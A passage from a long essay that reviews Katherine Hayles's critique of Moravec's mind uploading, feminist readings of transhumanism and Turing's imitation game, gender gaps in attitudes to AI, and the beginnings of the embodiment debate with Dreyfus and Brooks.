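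The conferences needed a model of the brain, as well as a measure of information, to make people look like information. They relied on one by Warren McCulloch, the neurophysiologist who chaired them, and Walter Pitts. Their simplified neuron fires only if the signals exciting it outweigh those inhibiting it by a set amount. If neuron C needs signals from both A and B, its firing represents the statement "A and B". If either signal is enough, it represents "A or B". Pitts proved that a network of such neurons can calculate anything a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can. McCulloch concluded that brains compute thoughts as electronic computers calculate numbers.

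Hans-Lukas Teuber, a young psychologist, wrote to McCulloch in 1947 that a robot might do the same things as a nervous system by quite different methods. McCulloch replied that his theory was so general that it must apply to both robots and people. Hayles points out that he had proved this only for the simplified neurons in his model, but she admires him for insisting that a signal exists only as "a proposition embodied in a physical process". McCulloch did as much as anyone to make thought look like computation, but he never supposed that thought could therefore exist without matter.

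### From describing a pattern to moving it

Hayles accepts that engineers can describe a pattern without mentioning its medium. She rejects the further belief that the pattern is therefore what really matters, and that it can move to another medium without loss. She calls this mistake the "Platonic backhand", after Plato's view that material things are imperfect copies of ideal forms. A theorist extracts a simple abstraction from the untidy world, as any theorist must, but then treats the abstraction as the original and the world as a blurred version of it. Hayles writes of Shannon's idea, "The theory decontextualizes information; Moravec decontextualizes the theory."

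She also draws an analogy with atoms, which consist mostly of empty space, though nobody concludes that people could discard their electrons and stop taking up room. Similarly, she argues, even if a physicist decides that the universe is fundamentally a kind of computation, that is no reason to think people could do without their bodies.

Shannon's mathematics supports Hayles more than she says. His theorems show that engineers can send a message over a noisy line with as few errors as they like, if they stay within the line's capacity. But the theorems apply only after someone has turned the message into symbols, and they don't determine which features of a thing the symbols should record. Choosing those features is the main difficulty with copying a brain. A scan could record how the neurons connect, how strong each connection is, which chemicals each cell contains, or where every molecule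 lies. Perfect transmission of any of these records would preserve the mind only if the mind depended on nothing the scan left out. Quantities that vary smoothly, such as the voltage across a cell's membrane, would also take infinitely many bits to record exactly, so any copy has to round them off, and information theory can't determine how much rounding a mind would survive.

Moravec tried to avoid this problem by having the patient compare the program with the living tissue, one layer at a time. Hayles writes that his surgeon "purees" the brain in a "cranial liposuction", but she leaves out the comparison, which is Moravec's main reason for thinking that nothing is lost. A better objection is that Moravec's pattern identity covers the body as well as the head, yet his surgeon copies only the brain. So someone could accept pattern identity and still say that the operation loses part of the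 pattern.

### The self that owns its body

Hayles thought that enthusiasts for uploading, who often announced that the age of the human was ending, were prolonging one idea of the human, which she calls the liberal humanist subject. This is the Enlightenment picture of a person as a rational, self-owning individual whose body is a possession. She takes it from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who found in Thomas Hobbes and John Locke an individual who is "proprietor of his own person or capacities" and owes society nothing for them.

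An owner is distinct from what it owns, so a self that owns its body is not the same as that body. Hayles argues that this distinction let liberal thinkers make claims about human beings in general, because they could treat sex and race as features of the body and ignore them when describing the self. She gives anorexia as an extreme case of this separation. In Gillian Brown's study of anorexia, one sufferer describes her body as a kingdom she rules as absolute dictator.

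On this view, a patient who chooses uploading is still the old self-owning individual, who has exchanged one possession for another and gained the privilege of not having to die. Hayles therefore calls it "lethal" to combine this older self with the posthuman one, a pattern joined to machines, though she does not object to the posthuman as such.

Her reading fits Moravec's operation, in which the patient controls the procedure and receives a body in the style he prefers. It fits the rest of his forecast much less well, because few liberals would see the ruthless competition among his emigrants to space as freedom.

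Hayles might have found a much closer connection to uploading in Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* than in his writing on property. In the *Essay*, Locke imagines that the soul of a prince, with all the prince's memories, enters the body of a cobbler, and he concludes that the resulting man would be the same person as the prince. This thought experiment strengthens Hayles's argument that uploading continues an Enlightenment idea. But Locke published it about 250 years before Shannon's paper, so the belief that a person can change bodies can't have come from information theory. Shannon and Wiener supplied a technical vocabulary for an idea that philosophers already had.

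Weiss objects that Hayles condemns the liberal self without arguing against it. Hayles says that it is deeply entangled with domination and oppression, but never asks whether an autonomous self with clear boundaries might be worth having. The idea of such a self helps explain why it is wrong to upload a man against his will, as happens in Platt's novel *The Silicon Man*, which Dery discussed. The simplest explanation is that his body and mind were his own. Hayles also accuses liberal thinkers of leaving out race and gender, but Murphy, in a mostly admiring review, *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, finds little sustained discussion of either in her own account of embodiment.

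### A posthuman with a body

Hayles hoped for a form of the posthuman that "recognizes and celebrates finitude as a condition of human being", rather than a return to the old humanism. People would use information technology without expecting unlimited power or escape from death, and they would remember that they depend on a material world they cannot replace.

Hayles describes thinking as something people do together with their tools and surroundings, rather than the work of a self in sole command of its body. Her main example comes from Edwin Hutchins, who studied how crews navigate large ships. Crew members work out the ship's position together, using charts, instruments and a division of labour. Hutchins used this idea to answer an argument by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined himself in a room, answering notes in Chinese by following a rule book for which symbols to send back.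 He would understand none of it, and he concluded that a computer running a program does not understand anything either. Hutchins replied that the whole room knows Chinese, though Searle does not.

Hayles also argued that people overrate their conscious control. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had insisted that humans must never hand over judgement to computers. She answered that, on the posthuman view, "conscious agency has never been 'in control'". She describes consciousness as a small part of the mind that gets credit for what the rest does.

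This theory of thinking is hard to reconcile with her case against Moravec. If a room can know Chinese through paper, baskets and a philosopher who doesn't understand the language, knowledge does not seem to require any particular material. If people already do part of their thinking with charts and calculators, an advocate of uploading could describe the computer as another such tool, which eventually takes over all of their thinking. Weiss similarly asks what would stop people from gradually losing the sense of having a body as machines did more of their thinking. The only answer he finds in her book is an insistence that bodies are noisy and resist abstraction. He thinks this brings back the dualism she set out to overcome, by opposing unruly flesh to orderly patterns.

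Katherine Hayles's best answer is that the human body is the product of a very long evolutionary history, which she thinks affects behaviour at every level and which no machine shares. She concludes that there is a limit to how smoothly people and machines can combine.

The conclusion rests on embodiment, the dependence of thought on having a particular body in a particular world. The strong claim about embodiment is that there is no intelligence without a body, and the weak claim is that a mind without a human body would be a different kind of mind. Hayles makes the weak claim and is willing to speak of intelligence in machines. If she is right, someone might well wake up after Moravec's operation, but the patient's mind would have changed. Moravec expected that uploaded people who gave up even their simulated bodies would stop being human. They disagreed about how soon the change would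 come, and even more about whether anyone should want it.

### What uploaders can reply

Hayles writes that for information to exist, "it must always be instantiated in a medium". Supporters of uploading can agree, since the computer in Moravec's story is as material as the brain it replaces. Moravec claimed only that the pattern of a mind could move to a new medium, not that it could exist without one. A novel survives the move from paper to disk in the same way. Hayles would answer that the medium affects reading, and she describes how computers have changed her own experience of print, but a reader who finishes the electronic version has still read the book.

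She therefore needs a reason to think minds differ from novels, and there is a fairly good one. Software moves easily between computers because engineers design the hardware so that its details don't matter. For example, any voltage above a certain level counts as a 1. Nothing in evolution required brains to work like that. Hormones, blood flow and the chemistry inside each cell may all contribute to thought, and there may be no separate layer of symbols for a surgeon to copy. This makes transfer without loss doubtful but not impossible, since a more detailed copy could include the chemistry too.

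Philosophers of mind disagree about whether even a complete copy would be enough to reproduce a mind. Functionalists hold that mental states are defined by what they do, such as responding to the senses and causing behaviour, so a machine in which the same things happened would have the same thoughts and feelings. Searle objected that simulating a mind on a computer no more produces a mind than simulating a rainstorm makes anyone wet. Functionalists reply that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and that thinking may be more like arithmetic than like rain. Hayles's book does not address this debate.

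The debate would have gone on much the same if the Macy participants had preferred MacKay's account of information. He defined it by its effect on a receiver, much as functionalists define mental states by what they do. An advocate of mind uploading who accepted MacKay's definition would have required the copy to respond to every message as the original would have.

Hayles's history shows that engineers had good reasons to leave meaning and medium out of their calculations, and that those reasons had nothing to do with minds. Information theory therefore doesn't support the claim that a person can be sent like a telegram. But the history doesn't show that the claim is false, and Moravec also argued for it from gradual replacement, an argument that has to be answered separately. Even if that argument showed that the copy had a mind, it would leave open whether the copy was the patient or a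 new person who remembered being him.

In *Wrestling with Transhumanism*, published by Metanexus in 2008, Hayles admitted that she had "naively thought that I had dismissed transhumanism once and for all". The movement had many more followers than a decade earlier, and she acknowledged that some versions of it did not depend on the idea she had attacked. For example, someone can want a drug that slows ageing without relying on any theory of information.

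The philosopher Russell Blackford replied to the essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He largely shared her doubts about uploading but said that she "never did make out her case" against it. He suspected that, like most literary critics who write about personal identity, she was out of her depth. Blackford did not explain where her reasoning fails, so his reply carries little weight as an argument. But his verdict is mostly fair, because she explained where a belief got its vocabulary and said much less about whether the belief was true.

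*N. Katherine Hayles and Humanist Technological Posthumanism*, a chapter in the book *Humanesis*, argues that Hayles never left humanism, because she still judges machines and codes by what they mean to human beings. When the chapter's author asked her about this after a public lecture, she agreed that meaning has a privileged place in her thought and suggested that people might be defined as animals that seek it, though she added that consciousness is not the only place where meaning arises. The criticism weakens her claim to have moved beyond humanism. It does much less damage to her case against Moravec, since she needed some human values to call his dream a nightmare, and the chapter itself describes her politics as admirable.

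### Reproduction and the people left behind

Hayles's 2008 essay also made a new criticism of transhumanists. She now called it "virtually irrefutable" that humans and their technology have always developed together, and she credited transhumanists with asking where this process was heading. But she objected that they described the future as something that happens to individuals, with little attention to families or societies. For instance, if nobody died of old age, the population would grow, and the young might have to support a great many old people.

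Hayles chose reproduction as the test because it connects each generation to the next. Moravec called intelligent machines the children of our minds and expected people to accept them as heirs. Hayles asked whether the feelings people evolved towards human babies over a very long time would extend to machines that engineers made in a completely different way. This question is more useful than her argument about information because it also applies to people who never upload themselves and are replaced by machines. Parents usually accept that their children will outlive them, partly because they love them. Moravec assumed that people would accept robots in the same way, but nothing in his forecast gives them a comparable reason to step aside.

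Hayles looked for answers in science fiction. In Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, people enslave their artificial successors and cling to any sign of their superiority. Greg Bear's *Darwin's Radio* and its sequel describe children of a new human species, whose parents love them but whose society hunts them. In Nancy Kress's "Beggars in Spain", a rich man has his daughter genetically changed so that she never needs to sleep, but her twin sister is born without the change. The sleepless have about eight more waking hours a day, and they grow rich and others resent them. One of them asks the daughter whether she would give money to a beggar in Spain, then to a hundred, or a thousand. Kress wrote the story as an answer to Ayn Rand, whom many Extropians admired.

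Blackford warned that fiction is awkward evidence, because a writer who needs danger and suspense has a reason to make any new technology go wrong. Hayles's use of Greg Egan's *Permutation City* shows the problem. She reports that uploaded minds in the novel find their condition unbearable and try to kill themselves within fifteen minutes. Some of them do, but Egan also follows several copies who choose to go on living. A story can show that a forecaster has overlooked a possibility, as Kress's does, but not how likely that possibility is.

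The sharpest disagreement was over justice. Hayles wrote that transhumanists seldom discuss who would have access to the new technologies, and that they overlook the majority of people in poor countries, who could not afford them. Blackford said he was "astounded". Like Goertzel, he had met heartless people on the Extropians' mailing list, but he also knew many transhumanists who worried about poverty, including European socialists and social democrats. Hayles's own evidence partly supports him. She quotes Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of transhumanism, which includes studying the dangers and ethics of the new technologies. It also includes making anti-ageing technologies "widely available", though she is right that the phrase leaves out who would pay for them. Blackford conceded that no transhumanist had a definitive answer to such problems, which he attributed to the difficulty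 of predicting the future and solving global problems.

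## In what sense is the vision masculine?

Hayles complained that transhumanists described a future of individuals, with hardly any families. Feminist scholars of technology added that the individual in these stories seemed to be a man even after he had lost his body. They meant at least four things by this. Men had built the institutions that produced the vision and had kept women out of them. Western thought had long treated the mind as male and the body as female. Engineers who called machines their children were imagining offspring without mothers. Only people whose bodies gave them little trouble, or whose bodies somebody else looked after, could think of a body as something to leave behind.

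Critics often treated these claims as one, but someone could accept any one of them and reject the rest. They also need different kinds of evidence. A college's statutes can prove that it excluded women, while the claim that a roboticist envies mothers needs evidence about his motives.

### A thousand years of clergymen

Noble's *A World Without Women* (1992) gave the historical claim its fullest form. He blamed the scarcity of women in the history of science on the Christian clergy, who dominated higher learning in Europe for most of the past thousand years. Many priests in the early church had wives, and some monastic houses took both men and women. But reformers in the eleventh century enforced celibacy, and the universities that grew up soon afterwards inherited the clergy's distrust of women. Noble thought that these attitudes survived the Reformation largely intact.

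Later history supports him. Until the second half of the nineteenth century, Oxford and Cambridge colleges generally made fellows resign if they married. The Royal Society elected its first women in 1945. Cambridge, where Alan Turing had studied, did not give women full degrees until 1948, two years before he published his test for machine thought.

In "A Masculine Millennium", the appendix to *The Religion of Technology*, Noble applied this history to the hope, shared by monks and engineers, of regaining Adam's perfection. In the second chapter of Genesis God makes Adam before Eve, and theologians blamed Eve for the Fall, so returning to Adam's first condition meant returning to a world without women. John Scotus Erigena, the ninth-century philosopher with whom Noble's story begins, taught that humanity had split into two sexes only because of the Fall, and that the resurrection would end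 the division.

In theory, though, Erigena's doctrine abolishes men as well as women. Hope for the millennium did not have to be masculine in practice either. The Shakers, an American sect that flourished in the early nineteenth century, believed that the millennium had already begun and were well known for their useful inventions. They also believed that Christ's spirit had returned in a woman, Ann Lee. Noble's thesis holds for the people he wrote about, who were nearly all men, but it does not fit the Shakers.

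Midgley found similar evidence in Francis Bacon. In about 1603 Bacon wrote a fragment, *The Masculine Birth of Time*, in which an older man promises to lead nature to a younger one, "to bind her to your service and make her your slave". Midgley discussed the phrase in *Science as Salvation* because she thought such images affect what people want from science. Some historians think that critics have exaggerated the violence of Bacon's language, and "masculine" may have meant little more to him than "vigorous", but the slave image still seems deliberate.

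The exclusion of women explains why it was men who wrote forecasts like Moravec's, but not why they wrote them, because similar universities also trained critics such as Joseph Weizenbaum and Noble himself.

### Mind as male and body as female

The American philosopher Susan Bordo looked for an explanation in the ideas themselves. In *The Flight to Objectivity* (1987), she read Descartes's *Meditations* as a response to anxiety. She compared the medieval universe to a mother's body, alive and continuous with the people inside it, and argued that the new science had expelled them from it. In her reading, Descartes made the loss bearable by treating separation as an achievement. He took the mind to be pure and detached and nature to be dead matter, and Bordo argued that this grouped whatever his culture considered feminine with matter. In *Unbearable Weight* (1993), a book about eating disorders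 and the female body, she argued that if people rank the body below the mind and identify women with the body, they will rank women below men.

The association is much older than Descartes. Aristotle taught that in procreation the male contributes the form and the female the matter. Moravec similarly separates form from matter in his account of pattern identity, and Bordo's readers could reasonably see an old ranking of the sexes in it.

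But some people used Descartes's division of mind from body on behalf of women. If the two are separate, nobody can infer anything about a woman's mind from her body. Descartes wrote his *Discourse on the Method* in French instead of Latin partly so that women could read it. One of his sharpest critics was Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia, who asked him in 1643 how a soul that takes up no space could move a body. Thirty years later François Poullain de la Barre, a follower of Descartes, concluded that "the mind has no sex" and that women should have the same education and public offices as men.

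Bordo's evidence is better at explaining why leaving the body sounds like an improvement than at showing that enthusiasts for uploading look down on women. Moravec's description of the uploading operation would fit a woman as well as a man. A follower of Poullain might even welcome the operation, reasoning that people who could choose a new body could no longer suffer for the sex of their old one.

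### The woman in Turing's game

Hayles found gender at the beginning of artificial intelligence. Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* introduced his test with a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges messages with a man and a woman who sit apart, typed to hide their voices, and has to work out which of them is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and if asked about his hair might claim that its longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help. Turing thought that her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, although she gains nothing by insisting that she is the woman, because the man can type the same thing. He then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

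Hayles observed that readers of Turing's imitation game usually remember the machine and forget the woman. If failing to tell a machine from a human being proves that machines can think, she asked, what does failing to tell a man from a woman prove? She distinguished the body at the keyboard from the body that the interrogator imagines from the typed words. People ordinarily assume that the two match, but the game is possible only because they may not. Hayles thought that this holds even when the interrogator guesses correctly. On her reading, when Turing asked what can think, he necessarily reopened the question of who can.

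Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, had called the version with the man and the woman "in fact a red herring". He thought a man who fooled the interrogator would have proved nothing, because gender depends on facts that can't be reduced to sequences of symbols. Hayles replied that Turing never presents the gender case as a contrast, but sets the two cases side by side as if to make the same point. She accused Hodges of distorting the text to keep gender attached to the body.

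Hayles and Hodges both go too far. Hayles is right that Turing does not mark gender as an exception. But Turing never suggests that a man who wins the game is a woman, so he can't have thought that the man's success and the machine's prove the same kind of thing. The game between the man and the woman measures how often a competent human impostor succeeds, and the machine has to match that rate, so Hodges is wrong to call the game a red herring.

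Hodges (2008), in *Alan Turing and the Turing Test*, later explained the rest of the design without mentioning the woman. He traced the game to Turing's argument in the 1940s about Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Critics said that a mathematician can see the truth of such statements and a machine can't. Turing answered that mathematicians make mistakes too, and asked for "fair play for machines". Hodges said Turing used typed messages to separate what he considered relevant to intelligence from people's senses and physical actions. Hodges conceded that Turing was probably least certain about this separation, and that critics have attacked it most.

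Gonçalves argued in *Can machines think?* that Turing designed his imitation game, including the woman's part in it, as a reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Turing's own university in Manchester. In June 1949 Jefferson gave a lecture against the idea that machines could think. Grey Walter had proposed to build electromechanical tortoises that would shrink from cold and bright light, and Jefferson predicted that a real tortoise would find such a toy "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". He believed that sex hormones produce peculiarities of behaviour that nerves alone could not explain. On Gonçalves's reading, a machine that imitated a woman well enough to deceive an interrogator would show that machines could learn behaviour Jefferson attributed to hormones.

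Gonçalves's case is circumstantial. Turing's copy of Jefferson's lecture has two passages marked in pencil. In one, Jefferson demands that a machine write a sonnet out of real emotion and be capable of being "charmed by sex", and in the other he discusses Descartes. The passage about hormones and the tortoise is unmarked. Gonçalves also reasoned that Turing, as a gay man, must have been sure that hormones do not determine how men and women behave. The authorities later had Turing treated with oestrogen, after his arrest in 1952 for a relationship with a man.

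Another difficulty is that Turing may not have meant the machine to imitate a woman. In *Computing Machinery and Sexual Difference*, the feminist philosopher Kind pointed out that Turing recommended giving answers "that would naturally be given by a man", which would be poor advice for a machine posing as a woman. Most philosophers therefore assume that the machine poses as a human being of either sex. Kind argued that the comparison with sex still misled them. In 1950 people thought of sex as having two fixed values, and she believed that the test led philosophers to ask whether a machine is intelligent or not, though they readily discuss how intelligent a gorilla or a growing child is.

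Kind's criticism fits some later philosophers better than Turing. Turing predicted only that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, and he spent about a quarter of the paper on machines that learn. If Gonçalves is right, Turing was also attacking the belief that glands determine how a person thinks, which makes it harder to call his vision masculine. Feminist critics have a stronger case against his claim that the game draws "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. Hayles saw the erasure of the body in that separation.

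### Offspring without mothers

Turing needed a definition of "machine" that would exclude "men born in the usual manner", since otherwise a baby born to two engineers would count as a thinking machine. He considered requiring the engineers to be all of one sex, but rejected the rule because a biologist might one day grow a complete person from a single cell of a man's skin.

Zoë Sofia, an Australian cultural theorist, examined the idea of birth without women in *Exterminating Fetuses* (1984). She discussed Stanley Kubrick's film *2001*, which ends with a giant foetus floating in space without a mother. Sofia compared such images with the myth in which Zeus swallows the pregnant goddess Metis and their daughter Athena springs from his forehead. Zeus takes over the mother's power and gets the credit for the child.

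In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates repeats a lesson he says he learned from a woman, the priestess Diotima. In her account, some men are pregnant in soul, and their poems and laws are finer children than human ones.

Critics found the same birth imagery among people who built nuclear weapons. Brian Easlea, a physicist who became a historian of science, collected examples in *Fathering the Unthinkable* (1983). After the first American test of a hydrogen device in 1952, Edward Teller sent a telegram that read, "It's a boy." Carol Cohn spent a year among American nuclear strategists, and her *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) describes both their language of birth and their jokes about the weapons' sexual potency. Leona Woods, the only woman present when the first nuclear reactor started up in 1942, hid her own pregnancy under loose work clothes so that she could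 keep working.

Cohn's most useful finding came from learning to speak as the strategists did. She enjoyed it, but found that she could no longer express her concern for the people the weapons would kill, because the language had no terms for them. The way of speaking mattered more than the speaker's sex. Moravec's description of robots as children may have a similar effect, because it makes it easy to forget the human children who would otherwise inherit the Earth.

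Stefan Helmreich's fieldwork at the Santa Fe Institute is better evidence than metaphors collected from books, because he could question the people who used the metaphors. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the resulting book, *Silicon Second Nature*, the artificial life researchers he interviewed included physicists from Los Alamos, ecologically minded biologists, hackers and former hippies. They are relevant to machine succession because, according to Tenhaaf's *As Art Is Lifelike*, the founders of the field insisted that their ultimate goal was simulated life that would succeed biological life. Tenhaaf adds that a second generation in the 1990s had more practical aims.

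In *Silicon Second Nature*, Helmreich concluded that artificial life researchers tended to see themselves as masculine gods of the worlds they made. One of his examples was Tierra, a simulation by the biologist Tom Ray. Ray started it with a single program that copied itself. The copying introduced errors, and the copies competed for space in the computer. Ray called the first program the "ancestor" and a "seed". Helmreich connected these terms with the anthropologist Carol Delaney's work on Jewish and Christian creation stories, in which the male plants a seed and the female is the soil that feeds it. The programmers of many similar simulations named the first organism Adam.

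More than nine in ten people in the field were men. One told Helmreich that he made artificial worlds partly because he was frustrated that he was not a woman and could not create "naturally". This is direct evidence for the claim about reproduction, but it comes from one man. Another researcher thanked his wife and their first son, joking that the boy had arrived at about the same time as individual number 15653 in his simulation.

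Much of the rest depends on how literally the scientists meant their words. Programmers routinely "seed" a random number generator without thinking of fatherhood. In *Artificial Life*, a separate study of such researchers, Risan noticed that they put quotation marks around some of their terms, sometimes with their fingers. They did this for a robot's "brain", but apparently not for artificial evolution. But one researcher told Helmreich that the likeness between living things and self-copying programs had become so exact that it would be perverse to call it an analogy.

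Helmreich's method also makes it hard for a programmer to avoid a charge of bias. He saw a heterosexual bias in programs that breed by mixing the code of two parents, and a masculine one in a program that left sex out. He seems to have softened later. A student essay in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Anthropology of Cybercultures* (2009) describes him returning to the same researchers more generously, seeking conversation more than critique. The field was also divided about doing without bodies. Hayles names the biologist Francisco Varela as one participant who rejected disembodied "organisms".

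A feminist might also welcome birth without mothers. Shulamith Firestone argued in *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970) that women would never be equal until technology relieved them of pregnancy, and she hoped for artificial wombs. But Firestone wanted machines to help produce human children, whereas Moravec expected machines to replace them. Moravec's vision is troubling because a few engineers would produce the heirs and everyone else would have to make way for them, which is as bad for fathers as for mothers.

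### Who can afford to forget a body

The claim about privilege was the most practical of the four. Allucquère Rosanne Stone, who studied early online communities, called forgetting the body "an old Cartesian trick" in *Will the Real Body Please Stand Up?* (1991). However virtual a person becomes, she wrote, "there is always a body attached". She argued that the trick works because other people, usually women and members of minorities, do the physical labour that allows somebody to forget.

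Stone enjoyed what people could do with invented selves, but she also knew the harm they could cause. She retold the story of "Julie", who joined an online conference in the 1980s, described herself as a severely disabled older woman who typed with a stick fixed to her head, and became a trusted friend to other women there. Julie was a male psychiatrist. He had repeatedly passed as a woman, as the man in Turing's game tries to do, and some of the women he had deceived felt violated when they found out.

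Anne Balsamo applied the argument to virtual reality in *Technologies of the Gendered Body* (1996). She maintained that users feel bodiless in cyberspace only by suppressing their awareness of their physical bodies. At the same time, doctors and employers were watching women's bodies more closely than ever, especially during pregnancy. Claudia Springer's *Electronic Eros* (1996) showed that films and comics about people merging with computers were full of huge muscles and exaggerated breasts, so the old images of men and women survived in stories that were supposed to be about leaving the body behind.

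The film scholar Vivian Sobchack read the French theorist Jean Baudrillard's praise of *Crash*, J. G. Ballard's novel about people sexually excited by car accidents, after surgeons had amputated her left leg above the knee because of cancer. In a 1995 essay she wished Baudrillard a little pain to bring him back to his senses. She was glad of her artificial leg, but learning to walk on it had made her feel how much she depended on her body, not that her body was obsolete.

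Alison Adam applied this criticism to AI in *Artificial Knowing* (1998). One of her main examples was Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down by hand the common sense that people use without noticing. Adam thought its builders had mistaken the outlook of educated, mostly male Western professionals for everyone's common sense. She also found little place in AI for what people learn by caring for bodies, such as how to feed a baby or lift a sick parent, and women have done most of that work.

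This argument rests only on the fact that some people have to attend to bodies all day and others don't, without any theory about what men are like. But it explains neglect of the body much better than it explains a wish to escape it, because the people with the most reason to want a new body are those whose own body hurts or is failing. Sobchack drew one conclusion from her illness, but another patient could draw the opposite one without being privileged.

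### Haraway's cyborg

Donna Haraway, a historian of science trained in biology, refused to choose between leaving the body and going back to nature. She published *A Manifesto for Cyborgs* in *Socialist Review* in 1985, three years before *Mind Children*. Some feminists of the time associated technology with war and responded by celebrating women's closeness to the Earth, sometimes in the figure of a goddess. Haraway, who ended the manifesto with "I would rather be a cyborg than a goddess," thought this celebration accepted the old equation of woman with nature and only reversed its value.

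Haraway used the cyborg, which is part organism and part machine, as an image of what people had already become. She called it the illegitimate child of militarism and capitalism, and added that illegitimate children are often unfaithful to their fathers. In her manifesto she wrote at length about the women, many of them in Asia, who assembled electronics for low wages and damaged their eyesight and fingers so that other people could have weightless information. She warned that a world of cyborgs could mean the final imposition of a grid of control on the planet, but it could also mean that people stopped fearing their kinship with animals and machines.

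The engineers Noble describes want to return to Eden, but Haraway's cyborg "would not recognize the Garden of Eden". Moravec expects minds to shed their bodies, while Haraway wanted people to take responsibility for the mixed bodies they have. In *Situated Knowledges* (1988) she attacked the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere, and argued that knowledge comes from people in particular places who can answer for what they say. A forecaster who speaks for the universe about the future of mind is performing this trick.

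The weakness of Haraway's cyborg image is that it gives no guidance on which machines to accept. Sadie Plant, a British philosopher, took a similar starting point much further in *Zeros + Ones* (1997). She described women and machines as men's instruments, escaping control together, and seemed to look forward to the result, whereas Haraway would have asked who owned the machines.

### Women's and men's views of AI

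Polls show that men and women differ over AI mainly in how they feel about it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and found that 44 percent of both men and women had used ChatGPT. More men than women had used Google's Gemini (29 percent to 20) and Microsoft's Copilot (22 percent to 13). Chatbot use had risen faster among women since 2024. Yet women in the same survey were more negative than men about the future of AI over the next 20 years (Pew Research Center, *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men*, 2026). Regular use may differ more than occasional use. In a Gallup poll, 36 percent of men and 28 percent of women used generative AI daily or weekly, with a wider gap among people over 50.

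The pattern extends beyond the United States. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that men were more positive about AI than women in all nine countries of a survey, and suggests that women may be reacting to deepfakes and harassment. Jobs may be another reason. In a study described by SadaNews (2026), women's support for AI fell more steeply than men's as a net gain in jobs became less likely. PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* reports that women were less certain about AI's benefits and more often thought it had few or none.

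These results fit the claim about privilege best. If women expect to lose more from AI, that explains their doubts without appealing to Aristotle or the psychology of birth. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, since as many women as men have tried the most popular chatbot. But the questions were about tools, jobs and society over a couple of decades. None was about machine succession, or about uploading, as Laakasuo's were, and someone who dreads AI at work may have no opinion about minds spreading through space.

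### Essences and exceptions

In his interview with Lovink, Dery objected to critics who call machines and destruction male. A feminist critic had described the shows of Survival Research Laboratories, a group that staged battles between large robots, as repressed male sexuality acted out through destruction. Dery said that the essentialism of this charge, its assumption that men have a fixed nature, "frankly annoys me". He found the shows exhilarating and called their appeal adolescent. His objection also applies to any critic who says that men want to leave their bodies because they are men, though he was not talking about uploading.

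Most of the feminist scholars did not claim this. Noble described institutions and Bordo a culture, both of which can change. Stone's argument about labour would also apply to a woman with servants. The claim that men envy women's power to give birth is the most vulnerable to Dery's objection, but a critic could reply that men who build machines learn these metaphors from one another, as Cohn learned hers.

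Women among the transhumanists pose a greater difficulty for the claim that the vision is masculine. The artist and designer Natasha Vita-More wrote a transhumanist manifesto in 1983, before most of the men in the movement had published anything, and later became president of Max More's Extropy Institute. In 1997 she presented *Primo Posthuman*, a design for a body with replaceable parts and improved skin that would not age. Martine Rothblatt, a transgender woman who founded a satellite radio company, went further in *From Transgender to Transhuman* (2011). She argued that just as people need not keep the sex they were assigned at birth, they need not keep a body of flesh. She also commissioned a robot head modelled on her wife, Bina, as an early step towards preserving minds.

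A few women held the view, which refutes the claim that it makes sense only to men, though not the weaker claim that most who held it were men. Rothblatt reverses Bordo's argument by treating the freedom to leave a given body as a way out of the rules about sex that Bordo criticised. Vita-More, like other Extropians, wanted a better body more than she wanted to have no body.

The sex of the vision's supporters has no bearing on whether uploading would work or when machines will match the brain, and arguing otherwise would repeat the genetic fallacy. It would also undercut warnings about the machines, since many of the best-known people who give them are men too. The supporters' sex matters more to whether the outcome would be good. People learn what a change would take away partly by asking those who would lose by it, and a group that has never had to care for a child or a dying parent may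 overlook what disappears when nobody does. Engineers would have to decide which of "our" goals and values Moravec's robots shared, and in the field Helmreich studied, nearly all the people making such decisions were men.

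## Did machine intelligence turn out to need a body?

The feminist critics asked who was in a position to forget the body. Engineers have since produced evidence on a different question, whether a machine can be intelligent without one. The strong claim about embodiment is that intelligence requires a body, and an intelligent machine without one would disprove it. The weak claim is that a mind without a body could be intelligent but would differ from a human one. If this is right, researchers who compare the two should find differences connected with the missing body.

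### Who claimed what

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus stated the strong claim in the title of a 1967 paper, "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent", and developed it in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The AI programs of the time applied explicit rules to explicit facts. Dreyfus argued that no list of rules could tell a program which facts matter in a given situation, and that people manage without such a list because they have needs and practised skills. A hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the food without first ruling out the colour of the tiles as irrelevant.

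In his introduction to the 1992 edition, Dreyfus discussed neural networks, which learn from examples. He thought a network would generalise as people do only if it had a humanlike body and shared human needs, desires and emotions. This is close to the weak claim, because it sets a condition only for thinking like a person, and a machine might think in some other way.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who remembered Pattie Maes's talk on uploading, held part of the strong claim, though he did not think the body had to be human. In the 1980s he built insect-like robots at MIT that responded directly to their sensors instead of planning from an internal map. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world, and that reasoning and language would be fairly simple once a creature could move around and react.

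Hayles, who made only the weak claim, wrote in 1999 that thought depends "for its specificities on the embodied form enacting it".

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's views were closer to Brooks's than the word "disembodied" suggests. At Stanford he worked on a cart that steered by television camera. It moved about a metre at a time, stopping for ten minutes or more to process its pictures, and in 1979 it took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. In *Mind Children* he observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or do intelligence tests as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

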